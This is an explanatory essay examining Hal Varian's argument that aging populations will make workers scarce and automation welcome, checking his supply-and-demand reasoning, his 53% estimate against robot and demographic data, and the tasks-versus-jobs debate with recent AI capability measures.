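# Hal Varian's argument that aging populations will make workers scarce and automation welcome

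## What did Varian argue, and where?

Hal Varian is an American economist who wrote two widely used microeconomics textbooks and was the founding dean of the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. He joined Google in 2002 as its chief economist and retired in August 2025. Fabien Curto Millet had taken over the title by May 2025, when the World Economic Forum (2025) interviewed him in that role.

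From 2017 on, while he worked at Google, Varian argued in a series of talks that rich countries are running short of workers and should welcome machines that can do some of the work. He summarized the argument as "bots and tots". Automation (the bots) lowers the demand for labor, while low birth rates and retirement (the tots) lower its supply, and most public discussion covers only the bots. Google develops and sells AI, so it had a stake in the conclusion. Varian's slides carry a notice that the views are his own.

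### Two curves that both move left

In *Automation v Procreation*, a slide deck, Varian (2018) drew the effects of automation and a shrinking workforce on one supply-and-demand diagram. In the simplest model of a labor market, the wage settles where the amount of work employers want to buy equals the amount people want to sell. If a machine takes over part of the work, employers want fewer hours at any given wage, so the demand curve moves left and both the wage and employment fall. If many workers retire and few young people replace them, the supply curve moves left. Employers then bid against one another for the remaining workers, and the wage rises while employment falls. In Varian's diagram, the two shifts together leave the wage where it began.

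Nothing guarantees that they cancel. Let automation cut the demand for labor by d percent at a given wage, and let aging cut the supply by s percent. Let a be the percentage by which employers reduce hiring when the wage rises by 1%, and b the percentage by which people offer more work. Then, for small changes:

change in wage = (s − d) / (a + b)

change in employment = −(a × s + b × d) / (a + b)

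Employment falls regardless of the size of the two shifts. The wage rises only if s is larger than d. If demand falls by 2%, supply falls by 3%, and a and b are both 0.5, the wage rises by 1% and employment falls by 2.5%.

Varian made the same point without the algebra in a February 2018 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, transcribed as *A Conversation With Google’s Hal Varian* (2018). He called the diagram "just a metaphor" from introductory economics. Hours worked will surely fall, he said, but the wage could rise or fall, depending on the size of the shifts. His case for rising wages therefore depends on showing that the demographic shift is larger, and later in 2018 he estimated that it was 53% larger.

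This diagram cannot show that machines won't cause mass unemployment, because it assumes that everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. When a questioner at the same talk raised the prospect of a labor shortage, Varian said he preferred to speak of a tight labor market, since the wage adjusts until the market clears. The bad outcome that this model does allow is a low wage.

### From the baby boom to "just in time"

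Varian began the demographic half of his argument by telling the Council on Foreign Relations audience that nobody knows what technology will look like in ten or twenty years. He said it is fairly easy, though, to predict how many people aged 25 to 55 there will be, because most of them have already been born.

The American labor force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) swelled in the second half of the twentieth century as the baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, reached working age. Women also moved into paid work in large numbers in the 1960s and 1970s. Neither group will add to the labor force's growth any more, because the boomers are retiring and the entry of women could happen only once. Retired boomers still consume, so the people still at work have to make what everyone uses. Varian noted in *Automation v Procreation*, an undated early version of the slides, that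 "Robots don't consume", which means they can add to production without adding to consumption.

How slowly is the labor force growing? In the IMF's *Productivity, Technology, and Demographics* (2017), a blog post from the International Monetary Fund, Varian said that it was growing at less than half the rate of the population. At the Council the following year he said half. His slides give these figures, which he credits to Gad Levanon of the Conference Board, a business research group (the ratio in the last column is simple division):

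| Decade ending | Population growth | Labor force growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 18.4% | 7.7% | 0.42 |
| 2020 | 10.5% | 6.5% | 0.62 |
| 2030 | 10.3% | 5.5% | 0.53 |
| 2040 | 9.3% | 7.5% | 0.81 |
| 2050 | 8.2% | 8.1% | 0.99 |

"Less than half" fits only the first row, and the 18.4% there is hard to reconcile with the US census, which counted just under 10% more people in 2010 than in 2000. "About half" fairly describes the 2020s, which Varian singled out as the decade with the slowest labor force growth ever. The gap then narrows and has almost closed by the 2040s. The table also doesn't quite match the diagram. A supply curve that moves left means less labor on offer, but in the table the American labor force grows in every decade. The number of workers shrinks relative to the number of consumers, and the argument makes sense only in those relative terms.

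Other countries are worse off, and Varian named Japan, South Korea, China, Germany, Italy and Spain as places with a serious demographic crisis. The usual measure is the dependency ratio, and discussions of his argument use two versions of it. *Our Misplaced Fear of Job-Stealing Robots* (Snyder, 2019), a report on a Stanford forum where Varian spoke, used the narrow version, which counts people over 65 for every 100 people of working age. The wide version also counts children under 15 as dependents. The choice matters when birth rates fall, because the number of children drops at once but the number of workers drops only some fifteen or twenty years later. A country can therefore look better on the wide measure for a while even as its retired population grows.

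Varian concluded from this that rich countries will be "in big trouble" unless each worker produces more, "which really means automation". He said automation is coming along "just in time to address this coming period of labor shortages".

Varian is making two arguments, and they can conflict. The first is that a scarcity of workers protects their wages against automation. The second is that automation protects living standards by making up for the missing workers. If machines make up for them completely, labor is no longer scarce and wages lose that protection.

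### The identity and the elder-care sum

For the living-standards argument Varian used an accounting identity:

output per person = output per hour × hours per worker × workers per person

The equation is true by definition, because the hours and the workers cancel on the right-hand side. Varian loosely labeled the three terms productivity, employment and participation. The participation rate is strictly the share of adults in the labor force, whereas his third term, workers per person, leaves out job-seekers and divides by the whole population, including children. He then wrote an assessment over each term, calling productivity growth "anemic", employment "full" and participation "declining".

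If workers per person falls and hours per worker cannot rise much, only higher output per hour can keep output per person from falling. For example, if workers per person drops from 0.50 to 0.45 as a population ages, output per hour must rise by about 11% to keep output per person the same. We can use the identity to calculate how much extra productivity an aging country needs, but not to predict whether automation will supply it or who will get the income.

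Varian calculated how fast productivity would have to grow to meet the need for elder care. The United States had 46 million people over 65, 15% of the population, and will have 98 million, or 24%, by 2060. The number with Alzheimer's disease will rise from 5 million to 14 million by 2050. Productivity grew by 1.3% in 2015. At that rate, GDP would be about 78% larger by 2060, while the number of people over 65 would double. Varian said the economy could cover that doubling if productivity grew by 1.6% a year.

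The compounding is right, since 1.013 to the 45th power is about 1.79 and 1.016 to the 45th is about 2.04. (The over-65s' increase from 46 to 98 million is 113%, though, which takes a rate nearer 1.7%.) But the calculation leaves out any growth in total hours worked over the 45 years, so GDP grows only through output per hour. Varian's own table shows the labor force growing by about 23% between 2020 and 2050. If those extra workers are included, at the same hours each, GDP rises by nearly 120% even with productivity growing at 1.3% a year. That is enough to match the growth in the over-65s without faster productivity growth.

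The test is also odd, because GDP would have to keep pace with the number of old people only if they used all of it. His percentages imply that the whole population grows by about a third, so in the gloomy case, with GDP up 78%, output per person still rises by about a third. GDP per older person falls by around 16%. That is a real problem for funding pensions and medical care, but a much milder one than being unable to support retired people.

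The result depends heavily on productivity growth. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper that Varian co-wrote, puts US productivity growth at 1.7% a year in the decade before the financial crisis and 0.5% in the decade before the pandemic. In Varian's calculation, GDP grows by 114% at the higher rate, almost exactly in step with the number of over-65s. It grows by only a quarter at the lower rate, so anyone who expects that rate to persist has reason to share his worry.

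### The record, 2017 to 2024

Varian developed the argument in public, and its strength varied from one occasion to the next. In April 2017 he discussed it with David Canning, a Harvard professor of population sciences, at a seminar during the Spring Meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. The IMF (2017) released a podcast on the subject on 28 April, and the blog post followed a week later. The Berkeley slides, which went online in February 2018, already contain the identity and the elder-care sum, but no estimate of which effect is larger.

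Varian gave the fullest spoken version of the argument in his Council on Foreign Relations talk, also in February 2018, where he was also most candid about its basis. One audience member, Stephen Blank, thought the argument too optimistic. He expected growing numbers both of people who work very hard and of people who do not work at all, with the gap passing from parents to children. Varian granted that this was possible, but replied that many such troubles come from a loose labor market, where employers can always find someone else, and that a tighter market with cheap online training might reverse some of them. When the presider, Peter Orszag, asked how Blank's point fitted with his analysis, Varian said that "analysis" might be too grand a word and offered "speculation" instead. He expected little displacement of workers in trucking over the next decade, but said it was certain in the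 longer term.

In September 2018 he presented the argument in Toronto at a conference on the economics of AI held by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The program, the NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists the talk as "Automation and Procreation". His slides are the main 2018 source for the argument and contain both the 53% estimate and the forecast of a tight labor market for the next 15 to 25 years. A month later he told an audience in Sydney that workers had been easy to find in the twentieth century and would be rather difficult to find for the next 25 to 30 years, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2018).

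Varian made his most confident case at Stanford on 1 February 2019. According to Snyder, he argued that real wages are more likely to rise than fall once aging and automation are both taken into account. A year earlier he had told the Council that wages could go either way; the difference was the 53% estimate. In October 2019 he presented much the same slides, *Automation v Procreation* (Varian, 2019), to California's Future of Work Commission. That month he also discussed automation and the tightening labor market on a podcast, *We Googled It (with Hal Varian)* (Feeney, Van Doren and Varian, 2019). He also gave a keynote at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which Bernstein wrote up for a local news site without giving the date.

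Varian later softened the claim. The American Economic Association's *AI/Robotics, Labor Markets and Demography* (2020), the page for a conference session on 4 January 2020, includes his abstract. In it he concludes that the demographic changes are "of similar magnitude" to the forecast effects of automation, at least for the next 20 years. He still expected a tight labor market for decades. But if s and d are about equal, wages hardly change in the supply-and-demand model, so it no longer supports the prediction of rising pay.

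Varian's *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (2018) is easy to mistake for the source of this argument, but it does not discuss aging or retirement. In this NBER working paper, published in July 2018, Varian examined how machine learning would change the firms that use it and the firms that sell it. He discussed who should have access to data, why extra data brings diminishing returns, how firms might set prices customer by customer, whether pricing algorithms could learn to collude, and what incentives firms have to protect security and privacy. He also described a shortage of machine learning experts, which he expected universities and online courses to ease within a few years.

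Varian made the argument again in January 2024 in the paper by Ben-Ishai and colleagues, which he wrote with five others from Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The six reason that GDP grows through productivity and the supply of labor, so when a population ages and labor supply stops adding to growth, more of the growth must come from productivity. They report that over the previous decade the wide dependency ratio rose by 18% in China, 9% in the United States and 8% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In that passage they worry about slower growth and do not argue that scarcity will raise wages. They also repeat Varian's view that technology tends to replace tasks and seldom whole jobs.

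They concede more about displacement than appears in the slides. They think widespread, permanent job loss is unlikely, but write that "some workers may lose their jobs during the transition", and they see no guarantee that those workers will find new jobs, have the right skills, or see better jobs arrive in time. They add that firms may use AI to replace workers even where its developers meant it to assist them. No later statement of the argument by Varian, from 2025 or 2026, has been found.

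## Is the demographic effect larger than the automation effect?

Varian's case for rising wages rests on a comparison of two estimates. In his September 2018 slides, he wrote that automation would lower the employment-to-population ratio (the share of adults who have a job) by 1.76% in the next decade, and that demography would lower it by 2.7%. He called the demographic effect "53% larger" because 2.7 divided by 1.76 is 1.53. But the two numbers cover different years and measure different things. On a like-for-like basis, the demographic effect is less than 53% larger, and it may not be larger at all.

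### The automation figure covers only industrial robots

The 1.76 comes from a 2017 column by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They measured how industrial robots had already affected American workers, rather than what machines might one day be able to do. They compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. To calculate each zone's exposure to robots, they multiplied the national spread of robots in each of 19 industries by that industry's share of local jobs, then added the results. Zones with many car plants have high exposure because carmakers use 39% of all industrial robots. American firms might have bought robots because their industry was already in trouble, so Acemoglu and Restrepo tracked the spread of robots through the same industries in other rich countries.

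In their model, automation reduces demand for labor when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect). It also raises demand for labor in the remaining tasks by lowering costs and increasing output (the productivity effect). The displacement effect was stronger between 1990 and 2007, when one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.37 percentage points and its wages by 0.73%, relative to other zones.

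*Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo's working paper behind the column, estimates a smaller effect nationally, because cheaper goods from the zones with robots help businesses elsewhere. Allowing for that trade lowers the estimated losses to 0.34 points for employment and about 0.5% for wages. Also allowing for the harm that factory job losses do to nearby shops and services lowers them to 0.18 points and 0.25%.

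Acemoglu and Restrepo also used an "aggressive" scenario from the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, in which the world's stock of industrial robots quadruples by 2025. They calculated that the added robots would lower the employment-to-population ratio by 0.94 to 1.76 percentage points between 2015 and 2025, and wage growth by 1.3 to 2.6%. The scenario adds about 5.2 robots per 1,000 American workers, a figure found by dividing either end of the employment range by the matching estimate for one more robot per 1,000 workers.

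Varian used the top of this range, which favored the opposing argument. BCG's main forecast was also milder, with the installed base growing by around 10% a year, or 2.6-fold in a decade. A trade article, *Robots will perform 25% of industrial work by 2025*, gives annual shipments by 2025 of more than 500,000 robots in BCG's baseline and more than 700,000 in its aggressive scenario. The estimated effect per robot also fell. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020), the final version of the study, found that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, as Brown reported for MIT's business school. With 5.2 extra robots per 1,000 workers, employment would fall by about 1.04 points instead of 1.76.

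The figure's narrow scope matters more, and it weakens Varian's case. Acemoglu and Restrepo's definition of an industrial robot excludes software, and BCG was writing about manufacturing. Snyder described Varian's comparison as using "the most aggressive expert estimates", but those estimates cover only one kind of machine and leave out AI that writes code or answers customers. If software lowers the ratio by a further 0.94 points in a decade, or about 2.6 million jobs at the 2025 adult population, the demographic effect will no longer be larger. For comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) show office and administrative support alone losing 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, partly because of AI, though total employment grows.

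### The demographic figure covers a different decade

The 2.7 goes back to *A new look at long-term labor force projections to 2050* (2006) by Mitra Toossi, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Toossi forecast the participation rate, which counts unemployed people as well as those with jobs, rather than the employment-to-population ratio. The forecast rate falls from 64.5% in 2020 to 61.7% in 2030, or 2.7 points before rounding, and no other decade in the article produces that number. Substituting one ratio for the other makes little difference when unemployment is steady, because the two then move almost together.

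The mismatch in years affects the comparison more. The robot scenario runs from 2015 to 2025, while the demographic decline runs from 2020 to 2030, when the baby boomers retire fastest. Drawing a straight line between Toossi's figures gives a fall of about 2.1 points for 2015 to 2025, which cuts the demographic effect's lead from 53% to 19%. The slide also calls both numbers percent, but they are percentage points. About 59% of adults had jobs at the start of the robot scenario, so losing 1.76 points means losing 3.0% of jobs. A fall of 2.1 points from a participation rate of 65.2% is a loss of 3.2% of the labor force. With both corrections, the lead is about 8%.

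Toossi's figure suits Varian's purpose very well in one respect, because the whole decline comes from the changing makeup of the population. The projection holds the participation rate of each age, sex and ethnic group fixed from 2020 onward. The figure's age also matters less than it might seem, since *Projections of the labor force to 2050* (Toossi, 2012) projects the same 2.7-point fall, from a labor force of 164 million out of 263 million adults in 2020 to 173 million out of 290 million in 2030.

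Later projections showed a smaller decline. For 2018 to 2028, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected participation to fall 1.7 points, from 62.9% to 61.2%, slightly less than the robot figure. Varian still used 2.7 in his October 2019 slides. Three months later, in his American Economic Association abstract, he made the weaker claim that the effects were of "similar magnitude", which is much easier to defend.

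### What the two figures imply for wages

Varian treated 1.76 and 2.7 as the distances by which the demand and supply curves move left. In the formulas for his diagram, with both slopes (a and b) again at 0.5 but the shifts now in points of the adult population, they give:

change in wage = (2.7 − 1.76) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.94%

change in employment = −(0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 1.76) / (0.5 + 0.5) = −2.23 points

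Even on Varian's own numbers, wages are less than 1% higher after ten years than they would have been without either shift. If employers and workers both respond less to the wage, the gain is larger (2.35% with slopes of 0.2), but still small for a forecast of "rising wages". The gain disappears if automation reduces labor demand by 2.7 points, and wages fall by 1.3% if it reduces demand by 4 points.

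A more serious problem is that 1.76 understates the shift in the demand curve. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how far employment falls after robots have lowered wages. At lower wages, employers keep some workers they would otherwise have shed, so demand shifts by more than employment falls. With both slopes at 0.5, the shift is twice as large, 3.52 points. Toossi's 2.7 needs no such adjustment, because the projection holds each group's behavior fixed. The 2.7 should therefore be compared with 3.52, and because 3.52 is larger, the wage falls.

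| Robot estimate | Demand shift | Supply shift | Wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76, treated as a shift (Varian) | −1.76 | −2.7 | +0.94% | −2.23 |
| 1.76, converted to a shift | −3.52 | −2.7 | −0.82% | −3.11 |
| 1.04 (2020 version), converted | −2.08 | −2.7 | +0.62% | −2.39 |
| 0.94 (low end), converted | −1.88 | −2.7 | +0.82% | −2.29 |

The slopes of 0.5 are only an illustration. More generally, if a is the employers' response to the wage and b is the workers', a measured fall in employment of 1.76 implies a demand shift of 1.76 × (1 + a/b). For wages to rise, that product must be smaller than 2.7, so a/b must be below 0.53. Varian's 53% is therefore the upper limit on this ratio, and on his figures wages rise only if employers respond to pay at most about half as strongly as workers do.

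Acemoglu and Restrepo's wage estimates suggest that the two effects are close in size. In the example, a supply shift of 2.7 raises the wage by 2.7% if nothing else changes, while the aggressive robot scenario lowers it by 1.3 to 2.6%. The demographic effect is probably larger than the effect of industrial robots alone, particularly with the smaller estimate from 2020. But this is far from showing that it is larger than the effect of automation in general.

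Varian's advice about method is sounder than his estimate. He urged forecasters to compare the impact of automation with a realistic demographic baseline instead of assuming no change. Suppose the share of adults with jobs falls by 4 percentage points in a decade, and retirement accounts for 2.7 of them. Someone who expected no change would attribute all 4 points to automation, when only 1.3 are left to explain. Forecasts of job losses often leave out this baseline. But we can't tell from the baseline whether people who still want to work will find jobs.

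### Labor supply since the forecast

The decade in the robot scenario is now over, and labor force participation barely fell. It was 62.7% in 2015 and 62.4% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2015 the agency had projected a much larger drop, to 60.9% by 2024 (*Projections of the labor force, 2014–24*), but the actual rate that year was 62.6%.

The demographers estimated the effect of aging accurately. If every age group had kept its 2015 participation rate, aging would have lowered the overall rate by 2.2 points, to about 60.5%, in 2025. That decline is very close to the 2.1 points interpolated from Toossi's article. But people's behavior changed. Participation rose from 80.9% to 83.6% among people aged 25 to 54, and from 63.9% to 66.6% among those aged 55 to 64, which offset nearly all of the effect of aging.

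Varian had expected something like this, since his slides list a stronger incentive to work among the effects of a tight labor market. But unemployment averaged 6.2% in 2014, so some of the rise in participation may have been people coming back after a long slump. Either way, workers who return when jobs are plentiful partly relieve the scarcity and hold wages down.

Work past 65 has added less to the labor force than Varian's slides suggest. They show the share of over-65s who work rising from 3% in 2000 to 12.4% in 2016. In Toossi's 2006 tables, however, 3.0% is the over-65s' share of the labor force in 2000, and 12.9% of them were working or looking for work. That rate rose to about 19% by 2015 and was about the same in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force participation rate for workers age 75 and older* (2019) gives projected rates for 2026 of 30.2% for people aged 65 to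 74 and 10.8% for those 75 and older, but the actual rates in 2025 were 26.7% and 8.5%. The pandemic seems to have had a lasting effect. The Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI, 2024) found that participation had returned to its pre-pandemic level among younger adults but not among over-65s.

Varian's table of population and labor force growth gives population growth of 18.4% for the decade ending in 2010, which is clearly an error. The table's other nine figures follow from the rounded totals in Toossi's 2012 essay, where "population" means civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions. That population rose from 213 million to 238 million over the decade, an increase of 11.7%. The labor force therefore grew 0.66 times as fast as the population, not 0.42 times. With the correction, no row of the table supports the "less than half" ratio that Varian gave in 2017.

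The slowdown in labor force growth that Varian expected is now beginning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the labor force will grow from 170.8 million in 2025 to 176.3 million in 2035, an increase of 3.2%, compared with 8.7% over the previous ten years. Using the agency's previous projection, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, calculated that falling participation will mean about 4.3 million fewer workers by 2034 than if participation rates held steady.

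Yet participation is set to fall by only 1.3 points, from 62.4% to 61.1%. Holding each age group at its 2025 rate gives a purely demographic effect of about 1.6 points, well short of 2.7. If robots spread in the next decade as fast as in the aggressive scenario, the automation effect would be larger than the demographic one, even using the smaller 2020 estimate, which converts to a demand shift of 2.08. The wage in the worked example would then fall by about 0.5%.

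The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2025) projects that 166.3 million of 349.8 million people (47.5%) will be working in 2034, compared with 161.3 million of 340.3 million (47.4%) in 2024. Workers per person, the term Varian labeled "declining" in his identity, therefore does not decline in this projection. The share of adults who work falls, but a fall in the share of children in the population offsets it. Pensions and medical care still come under strain, because an older person usually costs the public more than a child does, even though the number of workers per consumer holds steady.

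All these projections depend on immigration. When Varian repeated at Stanford that demography is easy to predict, he added "aside from immigration and catastrophes", and immigration is a large exception for the United States. Toossi wrote in 2006 that it was the most important and most uncertain assumption about the future population. The labor force is projected to grow by only 5.5 million over the coming decade, so an extra 500,000 working immigrants a year would nearly double that growth, and 500,000 fewer a year would nearly eliminate it. Immigration is the part of demography that matters most here, and it depends on policy.

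### Has the labor market been tight?

In 2018, Varian forecast 15 to 25 years of tight labor markets, which would last until at least 2033. The pandemic recession interrupted the tight market within two years, though that is not a fair test of a demographic forecast. Unemployment was back at 4.0% in 2024. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an average of 7.3 million people were unemployed, or 4.3% of the labor force, and the employment-to-population ratio fell from 60.1% to 59.7%.

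When the labor force grows slowly, unemployment can stay low even with very little hiring. HRD America (December 2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 while payrolls shrank. In a fast-growing labor force, flat payrolls would soon push unemployment up. But if the labor force grows by only 5.5 million in a decade, employers need to add just about 45,000 jobs a month to keep unemployment steady.

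This combination fits Varian's diagram, but it doesn't confirm his forecast of a tight labor market. Employers compete for scarce workers by raising pay, whereas nobody has much bargaining power when supply and demand are equally weak. Unemployment can be 4% in either case, so real wage growth is the better test of scarcity.

Official job projections can't settle the matter either. The Bureau expects 5.9 million more jobs by 2035, but it starts from the labor force and assumes full employment in the final year, so its method can't produce a shortage of workers or mass unemployment. The Bureau also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

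## Does automation take tasks or whole jobs?

Varian expected automation to lower the demand for labor only modestly, because he thought it takes over tasks but rarely whole jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as mowing a lawn, and a job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A job disappears only if machines take over every task in the bundle.

### One occupation in 270

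Varian's historical evidence is a count by James Bessen, an economist at Boston University. Bessen checked which of the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census had vanished by 2010. He attributed only one loss, the elevator operator, to automation, as Time reported. Varian added that even this occupation didn't vanish completely. Elevator operators also greeted visitors, answered questions and watched for safety problems, and receptionists and security guards still do those things.

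The count uses a narrow definition of automation. According to Fox News, another 32 occupations vanished because demand fell, and five because their technology became obsolete. Quartz's example of obsolescence is telegraph operators, who also lost their work to new technology, even though no machine took over their tasks one by one. But adding those five occupations brings the total to only six in sixty years, so Varian's claim still holds under the wider definition.

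The bigger problem is that an occupation stays on the census list whether it employs a million people or a hundred. Suppose software takes over 40% of the work of 100 clerks. Sixty clerks can then handle the same volume, and "clerk" is still an occupation. For all 100 to keep their jobs, the volume of work would have to rise by two-thirds. Retail salesperson, the first entry in Varian's list of the ten largest American occupations, is a real example. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that US employment in retail sales fell by 25% in a decade, probably because of technology.

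Bessen's other research is more informative about the number of jobs. Bessen (2016) found in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that occupations using computers have grown faster than others since 1980, but partly by replacing other occupations. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen followed the American textile, steel and car industries over two centuries. Automation at first increased employment because it lowered prices, which attracted many new buyers. Once people had most of what they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only a little, and employment fell.

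A simple formula gives the turning point. Let e be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and let g be the percentage growth in output per worker. If prices fall in step with productivity, then for small changes:

change in employment = (e − 1) × g

If productivity rises by 10%, employment rises by about 5% when the price elasticity of demand is 1.5 and falls by about 5% when it is 0.5. Clerical employment therefore depends on how much more clerical work customers want once it is cheaper, and we can't learn that from a list of surviving occupations.

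### Gardeners, hotel rooms and the cost of robots

Varian's present-day examples were two manual jobs, gardening and hotel housekeeping. His slides list 19 tasks for groundskeepers and 12 for housekeepers, taken from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that several million dollars and several years of research could automate any one of a gardener's tasks, but that automating all of them would be extremely difficult. Hotel housekeeping presents a similar problem because room layouts differ.

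Robots work best when they repeat one movement in a fixed place. Varian said that half of all industrial robots are in car plants, where manufacturers had spent a century making each worker's task as routine as possible. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the share at 39%. Varian also quoted Elon Musk's admission in 2018 that Tesla had automated too much. Snyder mentions a hotel in Nagasaki that had to stop using its robot receptionists and room attendants.

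Orszag, the presider, was not persuaded. He said robots could already work out the layout of a room, and military drones could enter an unfamiliar house and map it. He asked why machines would not take over all of a maid's work within a couple of decades. Varian asked what the Army had paid to develop that capability. Orszag agreed it was a lot, and answered, "But it exists, is my point." Varian conceded that more automation would probably reach such varied settings eventually. He insisted only that it would not displace millions of people overnight, and that they would have time to adjust.

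That is a reasonable answer about hotel robots, because each hotel would have to buy and maintain its own machines. But it turns Varian's claim into one about how fast automation happens, and workplaces can also be made less varied. His slides show a modern orchard where growers have made the trees as uniform as possible, which makes picking easier for both people and robots. He also points out that washing machines and dishwashers don't work the way people do. A hotel chain that can't find housekeepers could likewise build identical rooms designed for the robots it can afford.

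### Cognitive assistance and the four-day week

Varian expected machines to help workers as well as take over some of their tasks. He called one kind of help "cognitive assistance". A taxi driver with a map app doesn't have to memorize the streets, and a hotel worker with translation software can serve guests without knowing their language. Cash registers calculate change, and image recognition can identify a plant for a gardener or a dog breed for a kennel worker. An employer who can't find a skilled worker can therefore hire a less skilled one and use software to make up for the missing skills. Varian added that people watch how-to videos on YouTube 500 million times a day, often to learn a skill just when they need it. Several of his examples are Google products.

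When automation takes over a skilled part of a job, more people can fill each vacancy, which helps in a labor shortage. It also makes workers who already have the skill easier to replace. A driver who spent years learning a city now competes with anyone who has a license and a navigation app, so a shortage of workers protects that driver less than it was supposed to.

Varian also thought that people could take part of the gain from automation as free time. If productivity rises by 25%, they can do in four days what now takes five. He illustrated the trend with a slide on the American workweek, which fell from 66 hours in 1850 to 37.6 in 1940 and then leveled off, at 38.5 hours in 1955 and 38.6 in the latest year shown. Output per hour kept rising after 1940, so Americans have since taken the gain mostly as higher consumption. Varian's counterexample was the Netherlands, where the workweek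 was about 29 hours, which he attributed to flexible part-time work, subsidized day care and the tax system.

A shorter week also uses up the productivity gains that Varian wanted for supporting retired people. In his identity, if output per hour rises 25% and hours per worker fall 20%, output per worker is unchanged. An aging country that uses this gain for a four-day week can't also use it to make up for missing workers.

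### How lost tasks reduce the demand for labor

"Tasks, not jobs" sounds reassuring, but economists who model automation task by task do not find that it settles much. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, treat the economy as a list of tasks that either people or machines perform. In the simplest version of the model, every task receives an equal share of spending, so:

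total pay = share of tasks that people perform × total output

Suppose people perform 60% of tasks and machines take over a tenth of those. People's share drops to 54%, and their total pay falls by 10% if output stays the same. For the productivity effect to cancel this displacement effect, lower costs would have to raise output by about 11%. Investing in more capital and improving machines at tasks they already do also help, because both raise output without displacing more workers. The strongest offset to displacement in the framework is the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines, which raises people's share of tasks.

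The displacement effect is equally large whether machines take over a tenth of the tasks in every job or all of the tasks in a tenth of the jobs. Workers would much prefer the first, since most could stay in their occupation and do slightly different work. But in either case, Varian needed to show that higher output and new tasks would make up for the fall in demand for labor.

The evidence is mixed. *Labor Demand in the Past, Present and Future* (2020), a working paper from the economics network CESifo, presents evidence that automation has outpaced the creation of new tasks in recent decades and that demand for labor has fallen as a result. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, however, found that sales and employment rose at French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020. Employment even grew in occupations that researchers had classed as replaceable by AI, but it fell where firms used AI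 for administrative processes. Some of the growth may also have come from taking competitors' customers, in which case the whole economy gained less than the adopting firms did.

### Office work in 2026

We can learn little about automating office work from gardens and hotel rooms. A robot gardener has to see, move and grip things outdoors in all weather, while office workers mostly handle text and numbers on a screen. Varian's objection to Orszag about cost also matters less for offices, because a developer can sell the same software to all of them without building a new machine for each. Office clerks, customer service representatives and administrative assistants are all on his list of the ten largest occupations.

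Later in the same conversation, Orszag suggested that automation might start to displace lawyers and bankers, after decades in which technology had mainly helped skilled workers. In reply, Varian talked about cashiers, taxi drivers, kennel workers and gardeners, and added that information technology had augmented professional jobs too. His point about professional jobs fit the history up to then. Liu, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, found that technological progress in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for occupations that need more education and pay higher wages. Generative AI (software that produces text, code and images) may break that pattern, because it is best at the kind of work people in those occupations do.

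The Remote Labor Index is a fairly direct test of whether AI can do more than isolated tasks, because it uses whole freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. So the best agent still fails on most projects, but the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. A job also involves more than completing projects, since an employee has to find out what colleagues want and notice problems that nobody has asked them to fix.

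METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on new, harder tasks, mostly in software. They also report that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. But a 50% success rate is too low for most employers unless they can check the results cheaply.

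Models do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organization's tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work and says that performance drops substantially when graders judge the result as a whole. Varian's slides assign routine work to machines and exceptions to people. That division still fits these results, but his estimate of what counts as routine is badly out of date.

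Employers have also adopted the technology faster than "time to adjust" suggests. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, just over three years after the release of ChatGPT. Most used it in support functions, and firms expected only a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Using a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a company around it, so some of the time to adjust that Varian described may remain.

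### Fewer openings for young workers

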